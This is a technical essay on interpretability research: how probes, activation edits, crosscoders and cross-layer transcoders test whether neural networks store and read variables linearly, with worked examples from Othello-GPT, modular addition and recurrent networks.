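Researchers can best answer this question in small networks trained on simple tasks, because they know in advance which variables a solution needs. In each of the oldest cases, from 2022 to 2024, the answer changed when researchers looked more closely at how the network used the variable.

### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves. They never gave it the board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the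 time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, adding a hidden layer to the probe made little difference, so the better probes had not simply learned the game themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

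A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Labels and probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; linear probe | 75.0% |
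| Black, white or empty; probe with a hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty; linear probe | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for linear probes with the new labels, up to 99.5%.

The labels matter this much because color is a product of two variables. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m × t is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. No linear function of m and t equals their product, but a probe with two ReLU neurons can compute it as

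ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1.

The linear probe's 75% accuracy suggests that it found almost nothing about color. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty tile and guessed the color of the others at random would get about 76%.

Color is also the XOR of two variables that a probe can read. A wide random layer would make such an XOR readable too, but Othello-GPT's layers did not. This may be because the theorem about random layers assumes that few features are active, while dozens of tiles are occupied at once.

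### Editing the board

To test whether the network used the board, both teams changed one tile in its activations and checked whether its moves became legal for the altered board. Li and colleagues used gradient descent, adjusting the activation vector in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new tile. They repeated this at every layer from a chosen layer onward, because an edit at a single layer would leave later layers with information from the old board. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer.

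Each of the 1,000 test cases compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, taking as many predictions as there were legal moves. The table gives the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

| Change to one tile | No edit | Nonlinear edit | Adding a probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
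| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two edits flip discs about equally well, and on any given turn, turning a black disc white also changes its owner, so we can't tell from these error rates whether the network uses color or ownership. But the linear edit uses the same "mine" direction on every turn, while an edit toward black would have to reverse direction each time the turn changed. This is evidence that ownership, rather than color, has a fixed direction.

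Adding a vector can also work when it doesn't match the direction that later layers read, as long as its dot product with that direction is large enough. Other evidence is more directly about the components that do the reading. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fitted small decision trees to predict a neuron's activation from the state of the board. The trees worked about as well when they received the activation vector's dot products with probe directions instead of the true board. These neurons behave as if they read the probe directions, but the evidence comes from predicting their activations, not from an intervention.

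Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate the vector that each first-layer head writes when someone plays on a tile. For the heads that matched most closely, this vector pointed almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine of −0.862. So the network stores the fact that a tile is occupied by subtracting from its "empty" reading.

The board does not explain all of the network's moves. From about mid-game on, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes first get the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules late in the game, when most empty tiles are legal moves. It still uses the board then, however, because flipping a tile late in the game changed the moves as intended, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

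Later work has mostly accepted the linear account. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labeled boards. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses linear probes and sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT's residual stream to study how the model detects rule violations.

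Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, questions what such accuracies mean. He compares a probe's score with a floor, what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, what the full input can predict. In Othello, the list of moves shows who first placed a disc on each tile, and this accounts for what linear probes can read about black and white. Finding a disc's current owner also requires working out all the later flips, so a high score for "mine" and "yours" is better evidence that the network has computed something.

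### Which variable should we name?

The same weights gave a nonlinear result in 2022 and a linear one in 2023. Nanda and colleagues generalize from this with the example of a network that computes gravitational force. If one of its neurons holds the square of a distance, we could say that the network represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

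The access view is less subjective, because it depends on what later layers need. The force depends on the squared distance, so the squared distance is the more useful variable to read. In Othello, the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", but black and white swap roles every turn. A neuron can apply one rule throughout the game if it reads ownership, but it would also need input about whose turn it is if it read color. This explains after the fact why the network uses ownership rather than color, though it would have been hard to predict with confidence.

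### Seven days on three circles

The choice of variable matters for the weekday circle too. Its two coordinates can be read linearly, but a yes-or-no variable for Tuesday can't, because Monday and Wednesday give 0.62 along Tuesday's direction, where Tuesday gives 1. Even with a constant term, the linear read-off with the smallest maximum error gives only about 0.60 for Tuesday and 0.40 for its neighbors.

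A second circle at twice the speed reduces the overlap between neighboring days, and a third at three times the speed makes every day readable. The three circles take six dimensions in total. The table shows the dot product with Tuesday's direction on each circle.

| Days from Tuesday | First circle | Second circle | Third circle | Sum | (2 × sum + 1) / 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
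| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each of the other days gets the same three numbers in a different order, so their sum is always −0.5. The last column is a read-off, since it multiplies dot products by a constant and adds another constant. When one day is present at intensity 1, it returns exactly 1 for Tuesday and 0 for any other day. If no day were present, it would return 1/7.

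Six dimensions are enough because the seven days are now the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. A read-off can assign any values to the corners of a simplex, so "weekend" is as readable as "Tuesday". But this uses only one dimension fewer than giving each day its own perpendicular direction.

### How modular addition uses the circles

Some trained networks combine circles in this way. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, like a clock with 113 hours. The network mainly used five circles, while representing each number as a corner of a simplex would take 56 circles (112 dimensions).

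On each circle, a number a has the angle wa, where w is the circle's frequency. The network first turns the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. It then needs the angle of their sum, which requires products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The attention and MLP layers approximate these products with nonlinear steps. Before those steps, a probe could easily find the coordinates of each of the two stored numbers, but no linear read-off can compute cos(w(a + b)) from them.

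The final step is linear. The score of a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum, over the circles, of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The first factor in each product comes from the activations, and the second is a fixed number for each answer c. The output weights for c therefore act as a read vector made of cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each frequency w.

With a single circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.9985, a gap too small for a confident prediction. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another, so adding the circles' scores widens the gap. Unlike in the weekday table, the wrong answers don't all get the same score, but the network only has to give the correct answer the highest score.

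All three meanings of "linear" apply to the final state of this network. The circles lie in planes that add, probes can recover the coordinates, and the network's output weights take the dot products. This is one of the clearest cases of access because we can see the reader in the weights. However, the network was trained only on modular addition. Engels and colleagues could change Mistral's answers by editing a single plane, so we can't assume that language models combine several frequencies in this way.

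### A network that stores order as magnitude

The best-known counterexample to linear readability comes from recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and store all information about earlier tokens in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The network received the whole sequence before repeating it, so its state at the end of the input had to encode each token and its position.

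They expected each position to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced the dimensions for certain positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network produced the right mixture of the two. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens. For a third edit, they assumed that all positions share the same directions and replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled by factors that depended on the position.

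| Size of the state | Accuracy on the task | Swapping single tokens | Swapping pairs | Scaled edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks apparently stored a token's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The scaled edit also worked in the largest networks, which had separate subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. The case for onion representations in small networks also depends on the failed swaps and on the networks' gates, which let in less and less of each new token.

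A toy version by Csordás and colleagues makes the method easy to follow. It adds the first token's vector at full strength, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on. Assume that the vectors of different tokens are perpendicular and have length one. For the sequence B, A, A, the state is then

B + 0.4A + 0.16A.

The score is 1 for B and 0.56 for A, so the network outputs B. It then subtracts B, which leaves A with the highest score. It outputs A and subtracts 0.4A, which leaves 0.16A, so it outputs A again. The method works because each factor is less than half the previous one. Even if all the later tokens are identical, they add up to less than 0.67 of the current one.

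This storage is additive, so the scaled edit could work by adding a vector. But it breaks Olah's rule that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity, because 2.5 times "A in second place" is "A in first place". The second token also isn't linearly readable from the starting state. In the sequence B, A, C, the strengths are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. If all tokens follow the same rule, neither a score that rises with strength nor one that falls with it picks A, because the first picks B and the second picks a token that isn't in the sequence.

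The probe results were consistent with this. For networks with a state of size 64, a linear probe recovered the sequence with 1% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 4%. A decoder that repeatedly identified the strongest token and subtracted it reached 97%.

### Does the recurrent network itself read linearly?

The GRU's output layer is a matrix followed by a softmax, so it scores each token with a dot product, as in the toy version. According to Csordás and colleagues, the network reads every token linearly, but only when it is that token's turn to be output. The network then receives its own output as input, which lets it remove that token and expose the next one.

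This resembles the iterative decoding that Vompa used on a language model, except that here the network does it over time. The second token is not a linear feature of the state the probes examined, but it becomes one a step or two later. Even the first token may become readable only later, because the GRU updates its state nonlinearly before producing its first output.

A control experiment supports the idea that how a network reads its state affects how it stores information there. Csordás and colleagues trained other GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, so they could not peel off tokens in the same way. At size 64, a linear probe recovered the sequence from these networks with 89% accuracy, compared with 1% for the original GRUs. Training produced a different code because the networks read their state differently, even though the number of dimensions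 and the task were the same.

Onion representations are therefore a counterexample to the claim that everything a network stores is linearly readable as soon as it is stored. They don't show that a network can use a variable in one step without reading it linearly. It is also unclear how much they matter for current language models, because Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers and a network can only retrieve an onion's contents in order.

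In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) revisited the onion representation in a recurrent network that repeats English words. The network, an LSTM with 128 units per layer, had learned the 30,000 most common words as sequences of speech sounds. Later sounds again contributed smaller vectors, but the vectors' direction also changed with position, and those for the same sound in two distant positions were nearly perpendicular.

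Momeni and colleagues therefore compared the onion edit with a "spiral" edit that also rotates the vector. For edits meant to turn a real word into an invented one, the onion edit worked 63% of the time and the spiral edit 72%. Swapping subspaces worked at most 17% of the time. Rotation could in principle make positions easier to separate with dot products, but they did not test linear decoding, and they studied only one trained network.

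They also analyzed existing recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences, and found that later in a word, the response changed less from one sound to the next. They say this makes a magnitude code available in the brain, but they don't claim that anything reads it.

### Finding directions by their effects

In all these cases, researchers named a variable first and then looked for it. Another approach is to start from the computation that follows a layer and find which directions affect it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this for the words that a model is disposed to produce.

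Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activation vector at one layer and position shifts the final activation vectors at that position and later ones. For a very small change, this effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. They average this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts, then multiply it by the unembedding to get one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector's dot product with an activation vector estimates how strongly the activation pushes the model toward that token, now or later in the text.

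These are read vectors in the sense used here, but for an averaged, linear version of all the later layers together. They match what the network reads in the simple case where a single later neuron has the input vector r and raises a word's score by ReLU(r · x). The derivative is r when the neuron is active and zero when it isn't, so the average points along r.

If several neurons affect the same word, the average mixes their input vectors. The average can also miss a direction entirely. For example, if the word's score depends on the absolute value of r · x, the derivative is r when r · x is positive and −r when it is negative. If both cases are equally common, the average is zero, even though the network reads r on every text.

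Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless average the derivative across texts deliberately. They want to measure the model's general tendency to output a word, and the derivative in a single text would mix that tendency with whatever else the model is doing in that text.

They report several kinds of evidence that the model uses these directions. When they suppressed the corresponding part of its activations, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. The vectors also interacted with the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions did, as expected if many components write and read them. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found words for intermediate thoughts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "halfway" while the model was counting to five.

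The lens comes closer to the strong form of the access view than an ordinary probe does, because it uses the model's own later layers instead of labels chosen by a researcher. A map fitted to labels can learn part of the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues observed this even with linear maps, which sometimes implemented an algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task.

But the lens is narrower in scope than the access view. It covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, gives mostly uninterpretable results in roughly the first third of the layers, and leaves out most of the model's features. It also doesn't identify which neurons or heads do the reading. The lens could miss a variable that later layers use constantly but that doesn't consistently make any particular word more likely.

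### Behavior without an explicit variable

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic objection in 2024. A network may behave as if it knows something without a variable for it, so there may be nothing for a later layer to read. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit.

Smith's argument starts with a regress. If a chess program has an internal picture of the board, something still has to choose a move from that picture, and a second picture would only postpone the problem. At some point, the program must simply act in a certain way. It could have separate mechanisms that together move knights correctly, without storing a rule for how knights move.

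His other example is AlphaZero, which chooses chess moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it picks a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reason may exist only in the search as a whole, with no single part of the system holding a value for it.

One reply is that the decision still needs a variable. Smith accepts that some part of the system probably has to hold the choice of one move over another, but he points out that this variable doesn't explain the choice. Another reply is that the missing variables may exist in a form people don't recognize. An apparently tacit skill could rest on many linear features that have no simple names. Smith thinks one could distinguish missing variables from unrecognized ones by finding a structure that clearly does something in the computation but can't be described in terms of such features. He concedes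 that it is hard to design an experiment that tests linear representation by itself.

Othello-GPT's late-game moves show how hard it can be to distinguish these possibilities. The network often computed the legal moves before probes could find the complete board. It may have this skill without a representation behind it, or it may, as Nanda and colleagues suggest, combine simpler variables that could each be linearly readable, such as whether a tile is empty and whether the current player's discs surround it.

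The objection weakens the claim that a complete list of features would explain a network more than it weakens the access view. The argument from architecture covers only the variables that a layer uses, and does not imply that every behavior depends on a variable we could name. A network could therefore pursue a goal reliably without having a read vector for that goal, even if every neuron reads its inputs linearly.

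## Can dictionaries trained across layers test the claim?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest variables that no researcher has named, but it covers only one layer, so it can't show what happens to a variable in later layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary that covers many layers at once.

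### How a crosscoder works

One motivation for crosscoders was to avoid counting the same feature again at each layer. Suppose that "cat" and "question" are present in five successive layers, and that the model combines them into "question about cats" from the third layer on. In a similar example, Lindsey and colleagues count 13 features across five single-layer SAEs, because each feature is counted at every layer where it is present, whereas an ideal crosscoder would have only three. The other motivation was that neighboring layers may each compute part of the same feature, since they add their results to the same residual stream.

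A crosscoder takes the activation vectors x₁, x₂ and so on that the model's layers hold at one position in a text. It then works in two steps:

1. **Encoding.** Each latent has a separate encoder vector for every layer. The crosscoder takes the dot product of each layer's activation vector with the matching encoder vector, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a ReLU. The value of latent i is fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ₁ · x₁ + eᵢ₂ · x₂ + … + bᵢ).
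2. **Decoding.** Each latent also has a separate decoder vector for every layer. The crosscoder rebuilds a layer's activation vector by scaling that layer's decoder vectors by the latents' values and adding them up, along with a constant vector.

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Each latent's penalty is its value times the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors, so a latent with the value 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 at three layers has a penalty of 2 × 3 = 6. If the penalty ignored these lengths, training could shrink it by making the values tiny and the decoder vectors long. Another option is to join the three vectors into one, which has length √3. This would lower the penalty to about 3.5, and a latent that wrote to extra layers would get a smaller added penalty. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, which makes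 the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

A latent has one value for all layers, but its direction can change from layer to layer. If a model writes cat along (1, 0) at one layer and along (0, 1) at the next, a single latent can have both directions. The crosscoder therefore treats two directions as the same feature if they are active on the same texts.

The basic design is acausal, because a latent's value can depend on layers that come after the one it helps to rebuild. Lindsey and colleagues also describe variants that restrict what a latent reads and writes:

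| Variant | Layers a latent reads | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | All | The activations at all layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One | The activations at that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal crosscoder, or cross-layer transcoder | One | The MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

### Comparison with single-layer dictionaries

Lindsey and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, trained an acausal crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. But training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. When training used a lot of compute, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach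 the same loss.

The crosscoder's clearest advantage is that it describes the whole model with far fewer active latents than separate SAEs need for the same reconstruction error. A feature that persists through all 18 layers activates one latent in the crosscoder but 18 across the SAEs, one for each layer.

The weakly causal version used training compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one and slightly less efficiently than the SAEs. It needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal version to reach the same performance. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighboring layers. The loss improved steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no intermediate size stood out as a good compromise.

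### Do latents persist across layers?

Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. For some, the vectors shrank abruptly, but many latents kept substantial decoder vectors across most or all of the model. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted considerably, even between layers where the vectors stayed long.

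This drift is indirect evidence that later layers read the features. A feature that no later layer read or rewrote would keep its direction in the residual stream. If the direction changes, a later layer has probably added a vector that varies with the feature, which requires reading the feature or something that occurs with it. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Many latents had decoder vectors in both places, often pointing in quite different directions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features into new directions without changing them nonlinearly.

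A latent can have a long decoder vector at a layer without its value depending on that layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured decoder length and this dependence separately, using eight layers from the middle of each of four language models. Their first score is the total length of a latent's decoder vectors divided by the length of the longest. It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all of them. For the second score, they set each layer's activations to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input, recorded how much the latent's value changed, and divided the sum of the changes by the largest.

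In Pythia-410M, the first score averaged more than 7 and the second about 2, so a typical latent wrote to nearly all eight layers, but its value depended on only about two.

Demou and colleagues then designed the fmxcoder, which builds all its encoder and decoder vectors from shared components. In one version, training also hides each layer from the encoder 5% of the time but still requires the crosscoder to rebuild it. This version's second score was about twice as high. The language model was the same, so the score depends on how researchers train the dictionary as well as on how the model distributes its features.

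They also tested how well latents identified categories in six text-classification tasks. The table shows average F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no layers hidden | fmxcoder, layers hidden 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
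| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Hiding layers made latents depend on more of the model but lowered their F1 scores, so latents that draw on more layers are not necessarily better detectors. Each result comes from a single training run.

The standard crosscoder also had a higher reconstruction error than the SAEs in all four models. Demou and colleagues trained both with the same settings, so their crosscoder presumably had to describe eight layers with as many latents as an SAE had for one. In the earlier comparison, both methods had the same total number of latents, so the two results don't contradict each other.

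Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to compare one layer across 32 training snapshots rather than several layers. They took the length of a feature's decoder vector as a sign of how strongly the feature was present, and checked this with linear probes. Most of the features that formed during training persisted for more than 60% of the snapshots, while their directions kept rotating. The probes support using decoder length as evidence that a feature is stored and decodable, but they don't test whether any later layer reads it.

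### Why a crosscoder might test linearity

Researchers cannot tell from one layer's activations whether later layers use a variable. If many later layers depend on the variable, it must remain available to them. A dictionary trained across layers should then represent it as one latent with a substantial decoder vector at each of those layers, and researchers can test the direction of each vector.

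Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, sees a further advantage in crosscoders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, he describes a crosscoder as an SAE trained on the activation vectors of all layers joined end to end. Given the latents' values for a text, one can decode them directly to the last layer and calculate the model's predictions without running the layers in between. One must still establish how far the crosscoder can be from the real model, but Gross says this approach gets "really close to a proof" of the model's performance almost automatically. Single-layer SAEs would need a separate explanation of how the latents at one layer produce those at the next.

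This suggests a simple test of the linear representation hypothesis. If a model stores its variables as a sum of write vectors, a crosscoder should be able to find those vectors and reconstruct the activations from them. If the model stores them another way, the reconstruction error should be high. An error that stayed high as the dictionary grew would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a high error at a single dictionary size.

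A high error can also mean that the dictionary is too small or badly trained. In Gemma2-2B, Demou and colleagues found that a standard crosscoder explained 78% of the variance in the activations, while an fmxcoder with about the same number of parameters explained 86%. Both modeled the same activations as sums of fixed vectors, so nonlinear representation can't account for the difference.

### A latent can appear before its variable

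A low error can be misleading too. Suppose a layer stores cat and question, each with the value 0 or 1, in perpendicular directions of length 1. The next layer keeps both and adds "question about cats" in a third perpendicular direction. The obvious crosscoder has one latent for each of the three features. For a question about cats, the cat and question latents each write to both layers and the "question about cats" latent writes only to the second layer, so the penalty is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

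A different crosscoder does better. Its latent for questions about cats reads only the second layer but writes the full contents of both layers for such a text. The cat and question latents subtract its value from their own readings, so they stay at zero for these texts. The reconstruction is still perfect for every text, but the penalty for a question about cats falls to √2 + √3, or about 3.1.

This latent has a decoder vector of length 1.4 at the first layer, but that layer does not yet represent the combination. It holds only cat and question, and no read-off from it can return the combination with an error below 0.25. The crosscoder got the latent's value from the layer where the model had already computed the combination.

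The gap between Demou and colleagues' two scores shows that real latents often write to layers they hardly depend on. Hiding layers during training does not fix this problem, because it rewards the crosscoder for inferring one layer's contents from the others.

A weakly causal crosscoder does prevent latents from reading later layers. But its encoder still applies a ReLU, and that is enough to compute the combination from the first layer alone:

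- ReLU(cat + question − 1) is 1 only for questions about cats.
- ReLU(cat − question) is 1 only for texts about cats that are not questions.
- ReLU(question − cat) is 1 only for questions that are not about cats.

These three latents also rebuild both layers perfectly, again with a penalty of 3.1 for a question about cats. The crosscoder's encoder does a calculation that the model does one layer later. Researchers can detect this by fitting a read-off without a ReLU to the first layer's activations and checking how closely it matches the latent's value. Here the read-off's error would be at least 0.25.

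### What low error leaves open

The decoder rebuilds each layer as a sum of fixed vectors, so a low reconstruction error is mainly evidence of linear storage. It doesn't establish that a single dot product can recover each part, because onion representations in small recurrent networks showed that parts can be stored linearly without being recoverable this way.

A low error can be ambiguous even as evidence of linear storage. Suppose a layer stores an angle as a point on a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with 100 latents in evenly spaced directions. Only the latent whose direction is closest to the point is active, and its value is the point's dot product with that direction. The squared error is then never more than about 0.1% of the point's squared length.

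The result looks like 100 separate linear features, although the layer holds one continuous variable. The dot product between neighboring directions is 0.998, so only the encoder's sharp threshold separates the latents. None of the three variants rules out such narrow latents. Researchers have to examine related latents together, as Engels and colleagues did with the weekdays, and check whether the error is low only because the dictionary contains so many of them.

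A low reconstruction error at one layer also doesn't show what the next layer computes. If a model stores only a circle's radius, a radius latent may reconstruct the activations perfectly even though a later layer computes the area nonlinearly. Neither the acausal nor the weakly causal crosscoder addresses this directly, because both are trained to reconstruct activations. Cross-layer transcoders come closer, because they are trained to reconstruct the outputs of later MLPs.

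### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts this with SAEs, which only learn to reconstruct activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) criticizes SAEs for compressing activations instead of modeling what the network's components do.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent takes a dot product with the residual stream at one layer and keeps the result if it exceeds a threshold. It then contributes a fixed vector, scaled by its value, to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. For example, the prediction for the fifth layer is the sum of the contributions from latents at the first five layers.

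| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active latents per token | 88 | 235 |

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. The test left out the easiest prompts, using only those that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

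To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. This replacement model gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, but it may compute them differently. To check, they suppressed latents in the original model and measured how other latents changed. The influence predicted by the replacement model had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

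They also compared how the two models responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

These interventions are better evidence of access than reconstruction error, because they change a value inside the model and measure the effects. But fixing the attention patterns leaves out what the queries and keys read. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The method traced this answer to the tokens of option B, but not to the calculation that had identified that option as correct.

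### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because their latents can write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained on single layers produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into latents at layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues point out a disadvantage of the cross-layer transcoder. In the single-layer version, the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other. The cross-layer version shows none of this, so it misrepresents the original model's mechanism if the model works this way.

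*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network whose mechanism is known. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder can compute the same result in one step. Four latents at the first layer can each activate on one of the four inputs for which the result is true, and write that result directly into the predicted output of the second layer.

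With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the researchers' transcoder matched the outputs of both layers without ever activating a latent at the second layer. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the second layer doesn't read the XORs, even though reading them is all that layer does.

The penalty favors such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a latent's decoder vectors into one and base the penalty on the length of the result. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joined length is only 4. They also apply a function that levels off for large values, which further reduces the penalty for extra layers. One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths, as Lindsey and colleagues did, which would give 16 for the same latent. But the cat and question example used summed lengths, and its shortcut still had a smaller penalty than the obvious solution.

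The evidence from language models is less certain. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, single-layer transcoders contained latents for present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model continued a software license with "selling" instead of "sell", and its continuation of an invented license changed similarly. They found no matching latents in the cross-layer transcoder.

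The steering results suggest that the model uses an intermediate variable that the cross-layer transcoder misses. But no one knows the correct circuit for this text, so the single-layer transcoders could also be wrong. An example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that transcoders in general can match a network's outputs using a different mechanism. The network in that example computes an absolute value exactly with two ReLU neurons.

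### A test that separates storage, decodability and access

Given these problems, researchers could use dictionaries to suggest variables and then test each variable separately. A weakly causal crosscoder is a good starting point, because it gives a candidate variable, one layer where its encoder reads it, and a decoder vector for each later layer. Researchers would then define the variable independently of the latent and choose the test texts in advance. Some of these texts should combine the variable with other features in ways that the crosscoder's training data did not. At each layer, they would make three measurements:

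1. **Storage.** Take pairs of texts that differ only in the variable and subtract their activation vectors. The difference should always point in the same direction and grow in proportion to the change in the variable.
2. **Decodability.** Fit a read-off to that layer's activations alone, without a ReLU, and measure its largest errors on new texts.
3. **Access.** Change the variable only in the copy of the activation vector that one later component receives, and leave the stream itself unchanged. The component's output should change as it would for a text with the new value, and so should the model's answer if it depends on this component.

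In the example with cat and happy, the activation vector was (5, 3), with a cat value of 2. Researchers could remove cat for one attention head by giving that head (3, 3) while every other component still received (5, 3). The model would still store cat and a probe would still decode it, so any change in the output must come from what this head reads.

For a head that supposedly reads only cat, researchers could also make the opposite edit, replacing the head's input with the activation vector of another text that has the same cat reading but differs in other ways. The head should respond as before. Researchers should also edit groups of components together, since a second head may compensate if only the first loses the variable.

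Before applying the test to a language model, they could try it on cases where the answer is known:

| Variable | Linear storage | Decodability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the summed angle, just before the output of the modular addition network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
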